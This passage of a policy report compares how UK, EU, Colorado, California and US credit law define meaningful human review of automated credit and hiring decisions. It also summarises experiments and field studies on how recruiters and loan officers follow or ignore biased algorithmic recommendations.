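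The draft tells organisations to monitor these reviews because regular reversals may mean the system is performing badly. In 2019, the ICO warned about the opposite pattern. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. An override rate alone cannot show that reviewers did this.

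None of these criteria is final yet. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) said final guidance would follow in the summer. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, and on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

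### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) is the official summary of Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The law applies when technology "materially influence[s]" a decision about matters such as employment, lending or housing. A person's participation does not by itself exempt the decision. From 1 January 2027, anyone who receives an adverse outcome must be given a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days. They may then ask for the data, correct factual errors and request meaningful human review.

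According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), the Act requires the reviewer to be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. She must also not default to that output. This last requirement directly addresses automation bias, but it will be hard to enforce when a reviewer agrees with the system and says she considered the case.

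The state's draft regulations, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would go further. Duane Morris describes rules under which the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, the company would have to protect her from retaliation, and she could not use automated decision-making technology in the review. The company would have 45 days to complete the review and explain the result, with reasons specific to the evidence. Where possible, it would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. It would also have to record who carried out the review and when, the evidence used, and the reasons for the conclusion.

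These are the most demanding standards for an individual reviewer in any of the laws discussed here, but the right has limits. A company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft would make the company prove that a review is unreasonable, taking into account the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost and the company's size. The right to correct data does not extend to predictions or scores, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The attorney general enforces the law and, before 2030, must normally give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that the January start depends on the attorney general completing the regulations in time. The public hearing on the draft was set for 26 October, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

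California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027, are closer to the European model. These duties apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If nobody does this in a significant decision, such as one about a loan or a job, the business must give notice and generally let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with power to overturn the decision.

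Another California law, SB 947, takes effect in July 2027. It covers only discipline and termination, so it will not help an applicant whom software ranks too low for an interview.

### Reasons without review in US credit law

US federal credit law is older than all these rules and has a different remedy. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender uses a scoring system followed by human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage she failed.

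Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B requires a lender to have a person review a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets an applicant dispute an error in her credit report, and the bureau must then investigate, usually within 30 days. The investigation could remove a debt that isn't hers. But the lender has no federal duty to reopen the application after the report is corrected, so she may have to apply again.

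Reasons can make a later review more useful, because an applicant who knows that the lender counted a particular debt can say that it isn't hers. Reasons help less when every recorded fact is accurate but the record has no field for the missing one, as with the German customer living on severance pay. Colorado's law covers lending and would add a right to review, but it exempts specified entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

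### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as products, and its oversight duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Most software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk under the Act, as is software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop such systems, and requires them to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the bank or employer that uses the software, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to review each output. A bank could in principle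 meet these duties by having a supervisor watch the system as a whole while its software refuses individual applicants.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and recruitment software.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts the duty on the wrong party and asks for too little. Much automation bias comes from working conditions, and the provider does not control a deployer's staffing, targets or deadlines. Awareness also does not ensure good judgement. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still follow the ranking because she has 200 files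 to finish that day.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that automation bias is hard to prove. A regulator can't show that an overseer was biased just by showing that she followed the system, because the system may have been right. Proof is especially hard in credit and hiring, where nobody observes what rejected applicants would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it, and propose that the Act's accompanying technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

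Article 14 lists the power to override as well as awareness, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to provide support. These provisions answer part of the complaint. "Support" could be read to include enough time per case, but the Act does not say how much, and a provider can comply with the awareness duty by putting a warning in the manual.

### The tests side by side

The laws agree most closely on authority. They differ most on when the review takes place and whether every case needs one.

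| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR and draft guidance | Colorado act and draft rules | California privacy regulations | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision to stay outside the article; afterwards on request | Before the decision takes effect; afterwards on request | After an adverse outcome, on request | Before the decision to stay outside the rules; an appeal can replace the opt-out | While the system is in use |
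| Authority | Power to change the decision, according to regulators | Discretion and authority to alter it | Power to approve, modify or override; no steering by managers (draft) | Power to make or change it | Power to disregard or reverse the output |
| Competence | Required by regulators | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Training; knowledge of the subject (draft) | Ability to interpret and use the output | Necessary competence and training |
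| Information | All relevant data, according to regulators | Relevant data and factors | Primary evidence and the main factors behind the output | The output and other relevant information | The system's capacities and limits |
| Independence | No specific rule | No specific rule | Separate from the original decision-maker where feasible (draft) | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Records | General duty to demonstrate compliance | Record of how the person took part | Reviewer, times, evidence and written reasons (draft) | Not part of the definition | System logs, for at least six months |
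| Every case? | Yes, to keep each decision outside the article | Yes; spot checks are insufficient | No, only on request and if commercially reasonable | Yes, to keep each decision outside the rules | No |

Only Colorado's draft has a specific rule on the reviewer's independence. Elsewhere, an officer could in principle review her own refusal if she had the authority and training and considered the evidence. The table also shows why human review can be sufficient under one law and irrelevant under another.

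### A manager who approves a shortlist

Suppose an employer receives 900 applications. Software ranks them and sends a manager the top 20 as a proposed shortlist. She spends an hour reading the 20 files, removes two people and approves the other 18. She has the training and authority to choose differently, and could open any of the 900 files.

Her involvement is meaningful for the 20 people whose files she read. For the other 880, the result depends on how the decision is described, because a person chose the shortlist but only software rejected the candidate in 21st place. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can more easily misjudge whether a human took part at the right point. Because the ICO's draft criteria apply to each decision about a person, the 880 rejections are most likely solely automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults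 on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the regulator believes many employers get this wrong.

European law probably leads to the same result, though this is less certain. The ranking determined the outcome for all 880, which is stronger reliance than the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The doubt arises because SCHUFA involved a credit bureau and a separate lender, and the Court reasoned partly that neither would otherwise have to explain the score. That gap does not exist when an employer runs its own software, unless it bought the ranking from a vendor that keeps the weightings secret.

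To count as involved under California's regulations, the manager would have had to analyse the ranking together with other relevant information about the rejected candidates. She did not open their files, so the employer would struggle to argue that she was. However, the regulations exempt some hiring tools from the right to opt out, and a rejected candidate may gain little beyond notice and access to information.

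Under Colorado's law, her hour of reading matters less. If the ranking materially influenced the rejections, every rejected candidate may request a review. If 5 per cent of the 880 did so, the employer would have 44 reviews, which would take 22 hours at half an hour each. Under the draft rules, somebody other than the manager should do them where feasible. The employer might argue that the reviews are not commercially reasonable, especially once it has filled the post, but it would have to produce specific evidence.

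The AI Act would be the easiest of these laws for her employer to satisfy. She is competent, trained and free to reject the software's suggestions, and Articles 14 and 26 do not require her to open the file ranked 21st.

If the employer tried to improve its position by having her open five of the rejected candidates' files, that would be a spot check under the UK draft, and the other 875 rejections would still be solely automated. Reading all 900 applications at 25 an hour would take 36 hours. An employer unwilling to pay for that can still use the ranking in the UK if it treats the rejections as automated and gives the candidates the required safeguards.

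### Whether the threshold rewards token reviewers

Under Article 22, the UK rules and California's regulations, an organisation avoids certain duties if a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. Critics say these thresholds reward organisations for hiring somebody to click "approve". The applicant is then worse off than if no human had taken part. Her application is refused just as automatically, but the company says the law on automated decisions does not apply, so it owes her neither an explanation under that law nor a review of the decision.

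Suppose, to use invented figures, that a token review costs a lender 40 pence a file, the safeguards for an automated decision cost £1, and a genuine review costs £8. A lender that cares only about cost will choose the token review, which saves 60 pence compared with admitting that the decision is automated. If regulators expose one token arrangement in a hundred, the penalty must exceed £60 a file to outweigh the saving. Even a heavy penalty may only persuade the lender to admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards, because genuine review costs £7 more.

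Defenders of the threshold reply that token review does not meet it, because the law requires meaningful involvement. The Uber ruling supports them, since the court disregarded reviewers who made no visible difference. But the drivers had to go to an appeal court to get that ruling. A rejected applicant cannot see how long somebody looked at her file, and may not know she has grounds to complain. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Their argument therefore depends on inspections and on records that an inspector can test.

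The UK has also permitted more automated decisions, so a lender, for example, has less reason to disguise an automated refusal as a human one. Some incentive remains because the safeguards are still a burden. In exchange for a general restriction on automated decisions, people have received a right to object afterwards, which leaves those who do not know how to object, or who give up easily, worse off.

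Under the SCHUFA judgment, if a score already determines the outcome, a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not make the bureau's calculation a human decision. Colorado's law applies a similar idea more broadly by attaching rights to the technology's influence on a decision. A company there gains little by adding a token reviewer, because the applicant can still ask for a proper review.

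This seems the better answer to the complaint, but it has drawbacks. A lender whose analysts study every file carefully owes the same notices as one whose analysts do not, so the law gives it less reason to pay for careful work before the decision, although better decisions should lead to fewer requests. Companies will also have an incentive to argue that their software had no material influence. An investigator can at least examine that claim with data, for example by comparing the ranking with the list of people who got interviews, without working out what a manager was thinking when she approved the ranking.

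## Controlled experiments on people reviewing biased recommendations

Legal definitions of meaningful review assume that a trained person who has the file and the power to disagree will notice when a system is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption experimentally by building a known bias into a system's recommendations, showing them to some participants but not others, and comparing the choices. They can also avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using applicants whose performance they have already measured, so they know how well the rejected ones would have done.

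Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran an early experiment of this kind in 2019 that included lending decisions. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on people and algorithms working together, sets out three tests that Green and colleagues proposed. First, people who use an algorithm should predict more accurately than they would alone. Second, they should judge correctly how accurate they and the algorithm are, and rely on it accordingly. Third, they should use it without bias regarding race, gender and other sensitive characteristics. Later experiments suggest that the second and third tests are hard to pass, even for professionals.

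### Professionals who mostly ignored the software

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, tested recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To measure job performance, they had each applicant add up rows of four numbers for five minutes. To measure trustworthiness, they asked each applicant to imagine receiving a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and to say how much they would repay, which could be nothing.

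The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The generic models were about 91 or 92 per cent accurate, compared with 85 per cent for the fair ones.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic, such as a plus for "male", and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told these participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

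Participants' bonuses depended on their choices. A recruiter earned four points for every sum that one of her chosen applicants had solved correctly, minus the applicant's wage of 100 points. A banker earned whatever one of her chosen borrowers had decided to repay. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and the average bonus was about €6.00 for recruiters and €4.40 for bankers.

Most participants made little use of the AI. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

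The recruiters' own judgement did not make up for this. Without AI, they chose applicants who performed no better than a random selection, and having an AI did not improve their choices. Recruiters with either AI picked people who averaged about 60 correct sums. If they had always followed the AI's recommendations, the average would have been 65 with the generic AI and 61 with the fair one. Under the payment scheme, a recruiter therefore lost about 84 cents by not following the generic AI and 22 cents by not following the fair one. These losses may be overstated, because the researchers did not have a separate group of applicants to test the models on.

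*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that the participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The label fits if "better results" means more money, but it fits less well if a recruiter ignored the generic AI because she didn't want to discriminate. That would have been a good reason to give up 84 cents, but there is little sign that participants reasoned this way. Despite the warning, those with the generic AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair AI.

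Participants ignored most of the advice, but its bias still affected the results. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, participants chose fewer Italians, and the gender balance shifted towards men. Gaudeul and colleagues give two accounts of this shift, which agree on its direction but not on how far it went. The conference paper says that the generic AI produced discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the full report says that it reduced discrimination overall by offsetting the existing preference for women, but produced a bias against women among male participants.

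The fair AI did not remove the participants' own biases either. German participants still favoured Germans, although the AI gave no grade for nationality. Participants with a stronger stated preference for women or for Italians chose them more often, with or without AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether fair software might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a recruiter will hire a woman over a man only if she is at least two points better. If she would score 7 and the man 6, he might still hire her if his estimates are rough and he overrates her. With accurate software showing him both scores, he would choose the man every time. The researchers found no sign of this effect, since preferences affected choices about equally with and without AI. However, participants took so little notice of the grades that the effect could hardly have appeared.

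### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, all volunteers, so their views may not be typical. Several put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. One German banker asked whether he should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and said that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". Such a reviewer might recognize a discriminatory recommendation and still let it stand if he thought it served the bank.

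Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their earlier decisions had turned out well. Without feedback, they could not find out whether the AI was better than they were. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the JRC team responsible, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

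Some participants believed that they could weigh an applicant's characteristics in combination, whereas the AI merely added them up. This gave them a poor reason to distrust the AI, because its models could take account of combinations. The explanations meant to help reviewers judge the system presented each recommendation as a list of separate pluses and minuses, and Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged the mistake.

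### Shortlists that reproduced the software's bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found people far more willing to follow an AI. Of the 575 people recruited in the United States through an online panel, 528 provided usable data. Each participant made four shortlists, each time choosing three of five résumés for a job such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper.

Two of the résumés belonged to white men and two to men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and membership of student or heritage societies signalled race. A separate group of people had rated these four men's work histories and found them equally well qualified. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him because they took his selection as a sign of inattention. Every remaining shortlist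 therefore had two men from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants had four minutes to read the résumés for each job. They received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, whatever they chose. The researchers told them the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time, and did not mention bias until the end.

The first shortlist came without recommendations. The other three came with one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations, in random order. The neutral set included one man from each racial group, and the severely biased set included both men from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased set, the researchers measured how often three language models favoured white candidates and used those rates or reversed them. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with a white majority.

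| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One man from each group | 49% | 54% |
| White men about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| White men about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| White men only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white men only | 9% | 14% |

Participants treated the groups about equally when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, their rates did not differ significantly from the software's. Their choices were noticeably more balanced than the software's only when its bias was severe, and even then they followed its advice in 85 to 91 per cent of shortlists.

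The figure of 90 per cent is the share of shortlists with a white majority, not the share of places that went to white men. Each of those shortlists still included one non-white man. For high-status jobs, each of the four qualified candidates had about a 75 per cent chance of a place without AI. When the AI recommended only the white men, the chance rose to about 95 per cent for each of them and fell to about 55 per cent for each of the others, a large penalty for men with equally good résumés.

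The qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant who followed the AI did not choose a worse employee. The harm came from the AI's advice breaking ties the same way each time. A person looking at one shortlist would struggle to detect a moderate bias, because an unbiased system might also recommend two white men for a particular job. This bias shows up in totals across many cases, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time does not have. In the University of Washington's account of the experiment, Wilson says people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

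A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Those who said the advice was unimportant to them barely changed their choices when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but changed them by about 49 per cent when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. They may have been looking for the familiar kind of bias and missed the other kind.

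The researchers analysed 1,526 of the 2,300 shortlists. They dropped 345 that included the unqualified man, a sign that the reviewer was not paying attention, and others because of an early error in how often the software recommended each group. An employer cannot discard inattentive reviewers' decisions, so the results may overstate how well reviewers would do in practice.

### The effect of taking a bias test first

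About half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and their speed indicates how readily they associate, for example, white people with high status. Employers already use such tests in unconscious bias training.

Participants who took the test first selected candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype about 13 per cent more often. The university reported this as a 13 per cent drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. Wilson and colleagues found a significant interaction between task order and job status, but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant, and they describe the 13 per cent as a trend. For high-status jobs, the increase came from participants choosing Black and Hispanic men more often. In the comparison with Asian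 men, it came from participants choosing Asian men less often for low-status jobs.

The researchers also did not report that taking the test first made people significantly more resistant to the AI in particular. The test may have changed how they chose in general, including when they had no advice. Their scores did not help predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from the reminder about stereotypes. Participants drew up their shortlists minutes after the test, so the experiment does not show whether a reminder would still work on a recruiter's five-hundredth application.

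### Better software and less attention

A reviewer who knows that a system is usually right has less reason to check it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether this could make a more accurate system worse in practice. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. He paid their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

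The recruiters had to choose which applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's actual maths score. Some recruiters had no AI. The others each had software that was right about 75, about 85 or 100 per cent of the time. He told them how accurate it was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications so that they could learn how far to trust it. The remaining 32 counted towards the results.

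Recruiters reasonably followed the software that was 85 per cent accurate more often than the software that was 75 per cent accurate, but they also spent less time on each application and made slightly less accurate decisions. The difference in their accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, but not on the choice of whether to interview someone. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) estimates from the published results that recruiters were right 72 per cent of the time without AI, 75 per cent with the less accurate software and 74 per cent with the more accurate software.

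Dell'Acqua explains the loss of attention with a model, which a simplified version makes easy to follow. Let a correct decision be worth 1 to the recruiter, and let checking an application cost her *C* in effort. Checking always reveals the right answer, so it is worth 1 − *C*. Following software that is right with probability *a* costs nothing and is worth *a*. She therefore checks only if

*a* < 1 − *C*.

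If *C* is 0.2, the reviewer checks the recommendations of software that is right 75 per cent of the time, and gets every decision right. With software that is right 85 per cent of the time, she stops checking and gets 85 per cent of decisions right. The better software therefore leads to more mistakes, although her choice is sensible given the effort that checking takes.

The model explains the time recruiters saved better than their errors. It assumes that a careful recruiter is always right, but recruiters without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time. With the better software, recruiters would have done best to accept every recommendation, which would have made them right 85 per cent of the time. They were right 74 per cent of the time, so as a group they must have overturned at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100 applications, and more if they also corrected some wrong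 ones, even though they were paying less attention. With the worse software, they corrected about as many wrong recommendations as they overturned correct ones.

The more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the software that was 75 per cent accurate, but worse with the more accurate systems. They were more willing to rely on their own judgement, which helped only when the software was inaccurate enough for them to improve on its recommendations.

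Harvard's HBS AI Institute counts the experiment among its foundational research, but Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The result was barely statistically significant, and the instructions differed in more than the percentages, since Dell'Acqua told one group that the software had performed "very well" and the other that it had performed "well". Collins has more confidence in the findings on time and effort, and he would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one altogether. The figures support a strong case for that, but only for tasks where the recruiter can consider just one criterion and cannot learn anything beyond what is in the file.

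### Why one group followed and another did not

A strong recommendation moved choices from an even split to about 55 per cent in the JRC experiment and to about 90 per cent in the Washington experiment. The two experiments also differed in almost every other respect, and Dell'Acqua's experiment helps to narrow down the reasons for the gap.

| | Applicants in Italy and Germany | US shortlists | Maths ability |
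|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,411 recruiters and bankers | 528 people from an online panel | 181 professional recruiters |
| Task | Choose one of two, 12 times | Choose three of five, four times | Interview or not, 44 times |
| Differences between applicants | Measured differences in performance | Four equally qualified, one unqualified | Measured differences in maths ability |
| Bonus for good choices | Yes | No | Yes |
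| Time | No fixed limit reported for each pair | Four minutes for each shortlist | About an hour in total |
| What participants knew about the AI | Whether it used gender and nationality | Nothing about its bias | How often it was right |
| Feedback on decisions | No | No | On the first 12 applications |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Wilson and colleagues gave people four equally good candidates, little time and no reward for choosing well. The recommendation was often the only thing that separated the candidates, and following it was an easy way to finish. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, people could see differences in education, income and interview score. They had also been asked beforehand which characteristics mattered to them and shown a summary of their answers, so they began with their own rule and could apply it without the AI.

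Professional experience and a bonus did not stop Dell'Acqua's recruiters from relying more on software that they knew to be better. Their practice rounds may have mattered, because they let the recruiters see the software make correct choices. By contrast, participants in the JRC experiment never found out whether the AI's choices or their own were good.

The effect of the warning about bias is harder to assess, because Gaudeul and colleagues raised discrimination with users of both AIs, which may have made everyone more cautious. But the warning did not make people warier of the AI that discriminated than of the one that did not, even though these professionals were explicitly warned about a specific bias moments before they began. This is discouraging for the EU AI Act's approach of making overseers aware that they may rely too much on a system.

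None of these explanations is certain, because no experiment changed only one feature. Researchers could find out how much a bonus and a warning each contribute by giving them to Wilson's participants one at a time.

For applicants, however, the difference between following and aversion matters less than it first appears. If software choosing between a man and an equally qualified woman recommends the man 70 per cent of the time, reviewers who always follow it will also choose the man 70 per cent of the time. Reviewers who follow it in a random half of cases and toss a coin in the rest will choose the man 60 per cent of the time. The second group looks much more independent and would have a high override rate, but it still passes on half of the bias. If the software were fair, reviewing this way would lose half of its benefit.

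To remove a bias, reviewers have to reject biased recommendations more often than sound ones. The professionals in the JRC experiment rejected both equally often, and the participants in Washington adopted almost all of the bias when it was moderate. Both groups did poorly on the second of Green's tests, although the JRC professionals relied on the software too little and the Washington participants relied on it too much.

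### The files that every participant could open

In all three experiments, the participants could see every candidate. The JRC's professionals saw both applicants in each pair, Wilson's participants could read all five résumés, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters received all 44 applications. The experiments therefore measure whether people recognise an error they are able to see. They do not measure the effect of software that keeps reviewers from opening an application, or of managers who overrule reviewers' corrections.

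The omission greatly affects the result in Washington. When the software recommended only white men for high-status jobs, each qualified non-white man still had about a 55 per cent chance of a place, partly because participants had three places to fill and only two recommendations. If the software had shown participants only the candidates it recommended, his chance would have been zero.

Wilson and colleagues argue that people usually work alongside the software, citing a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. But an employer may count it as human review when a manager only approves a ranked shortlist, and that manager is in a very different position from an experiment participant with five résumés on the screen.

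The experiments may also understate what a reviewer can do. Participants had only a fixed set of facts, most of which the software had already used, and could not call an applicant to ask about a gap in a work history or a missed payment. The experiments fairly test whether people can correct a prediction from the same data, but not whether they can gather soft information.

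## What lenders' field experiments and records show

Unlike the participants in those experiments, a loan officer can question the applicant if her bank organises the work in a way that allows it. Züger and colleagues reconstructed the process at German banks for consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and interviewed 19 people from lenders, the credit bureau SCHUFA, the financial regulator and debt advice services, among others.

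### The traffic light in German consumer credit

The bank combines an outside score, usually SCHUFA's, with its own rating of the customer's income, spending and account history. Its software then shows the adviser at the front desk a coloured light. Green means she should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow, the referral band, means the software has no clear answer, so she passes the file to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decide largely independently of the software. The software follows fairly simple rules set by managers and does not use machine learning.

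An applicant with a red light normally never reaches the analyst, even if the cause is an error in SCHUFA's records.

Advisers can also bypass the software by starting a manual process when the form does not fit the customer. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that went through because a colleague suggested doing everything by hand. But somebody has to notice that the case is unusual. People who apply online fill in the form alone, and one interviewee complained that these forms have no free-text field for explanations.

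Analysts who do receive a file have a lot of latitude, and their work is closer to a fresh assessment than to a check of the software. How they use this latitude depends partly on the bank's incentives. An analyst whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one rewarded for the amount she lends. An analyst who fears serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to depart from the software's recommendation. Her understanding of the system matters too. Züger and colleagues found that staff who worked closely with the software called it AI, while managers explained that it only followed rules. Some interviewees thought human expertise was superior, and others thought the software was more objective.

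This freedom can also hurt applicants. One adviser said that colleagues in the credit department turn down a sound business customer because the bank once had a default in the same industry. A researcher had heard a lender's representative say that his bank would refuse even a consumer loan with good figures if the employee had a bad gut feeling. Züger and colleagues had no repayment data, so they could not tell whether the analysts' decisions were better than the software's.

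### Car loans decided by machines or by people

Starting in 2013, a large US car-loan company randomly assigned each application to either a machine or a human underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. About 2 million applications led to about 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Shams and Nguyen report that the machine's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable than the humans' and 6.8 per cent less likely to default, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. About 23 per cent of all the loans defaulted.

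People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for referral bands, because banks tend to send people the cases that are hard for the software.

The underwriters' working conditions may explain part of their poor results. Car dealers auction these loans, so an underwriter who offers a low interest rate is more likely to win the loan, and she earns commission. The company restricted loans of more than 125 per cent of the car's value to high-risk borrowers, and human underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit. In slides on the experiment, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported that the machine's default rate on such loans was about 8 percentage points lower than the humans' after three years.

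The human underwriters also had to follow company guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set the same rate for everyone in a tier, while the machine put the risk factors into an equation. Some of the machine's advantage may therefore come from finer pricing, which the company could have let its underwriters use too.

The experiment is strong evidence about replacing people with software but weaker evidence about review, because the underwriters did not start from the machine's decision. It also does not count wrongful rejections. Only about 7 per cent of the applications became loans with this company, and it has no repayment records for the rest, some of which it refused and some of which it lost to rival bidders.

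### A slider for adjusting the recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested an arrangement closer to human review. The lenders were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores their customers and recommends a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering that limit and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half still saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

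The suppliers with the slider used it, and the gap between what they lent and what the software recommended grew by 18 per cent more than in the other group. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Their increases were much larger on average than their cuts.

Over the next three months, customers of the suppliers with the slider improved more in both payment behaviour and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts, so the suppliers' judgment seems to have helped most where the software had the least information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for other customers.

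In the car-loan results, by contrast, people did worst on the hardest cases. The results may differ because a supplier can trade with a customer for years and see how its orders change, whereas the car-loan underwriter deals with a dealer and never gets to know the borrower. A case that is hard to predict from data is worth giving to a person only if that person knows something the data leave out.

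Discretion made credit risk worse when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. Those suppliers also gained more orders afterwards, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately. Software that predicts only late payment would count such an override as a mistake, even if the supplier made money from it.

The experiment compared more discretion with less, because suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation within their employers' limits. It was also short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

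### Showing reviewers the algorithm's reasons

A reviewer who doesn't know the applicant needs another way to recognise a bad recommendation. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. Humans and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four arrangements.

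Evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm were most useful when its output appeared inconsistent. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan but list a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors, which would give the evaluator a specific reason to look again. When evaluators merely reasoned differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often but made no better decisions.

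In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that showing evaluators the reasons did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more selective and effective. A lender that tracked only its override rate would have missed this improvement. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

Lu also said the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. This is the result that matters most to applicants, and few lending studies report a similar one. But he gave no figures in the interview and did not explain how the team knew which rejected applicants would have repaid.

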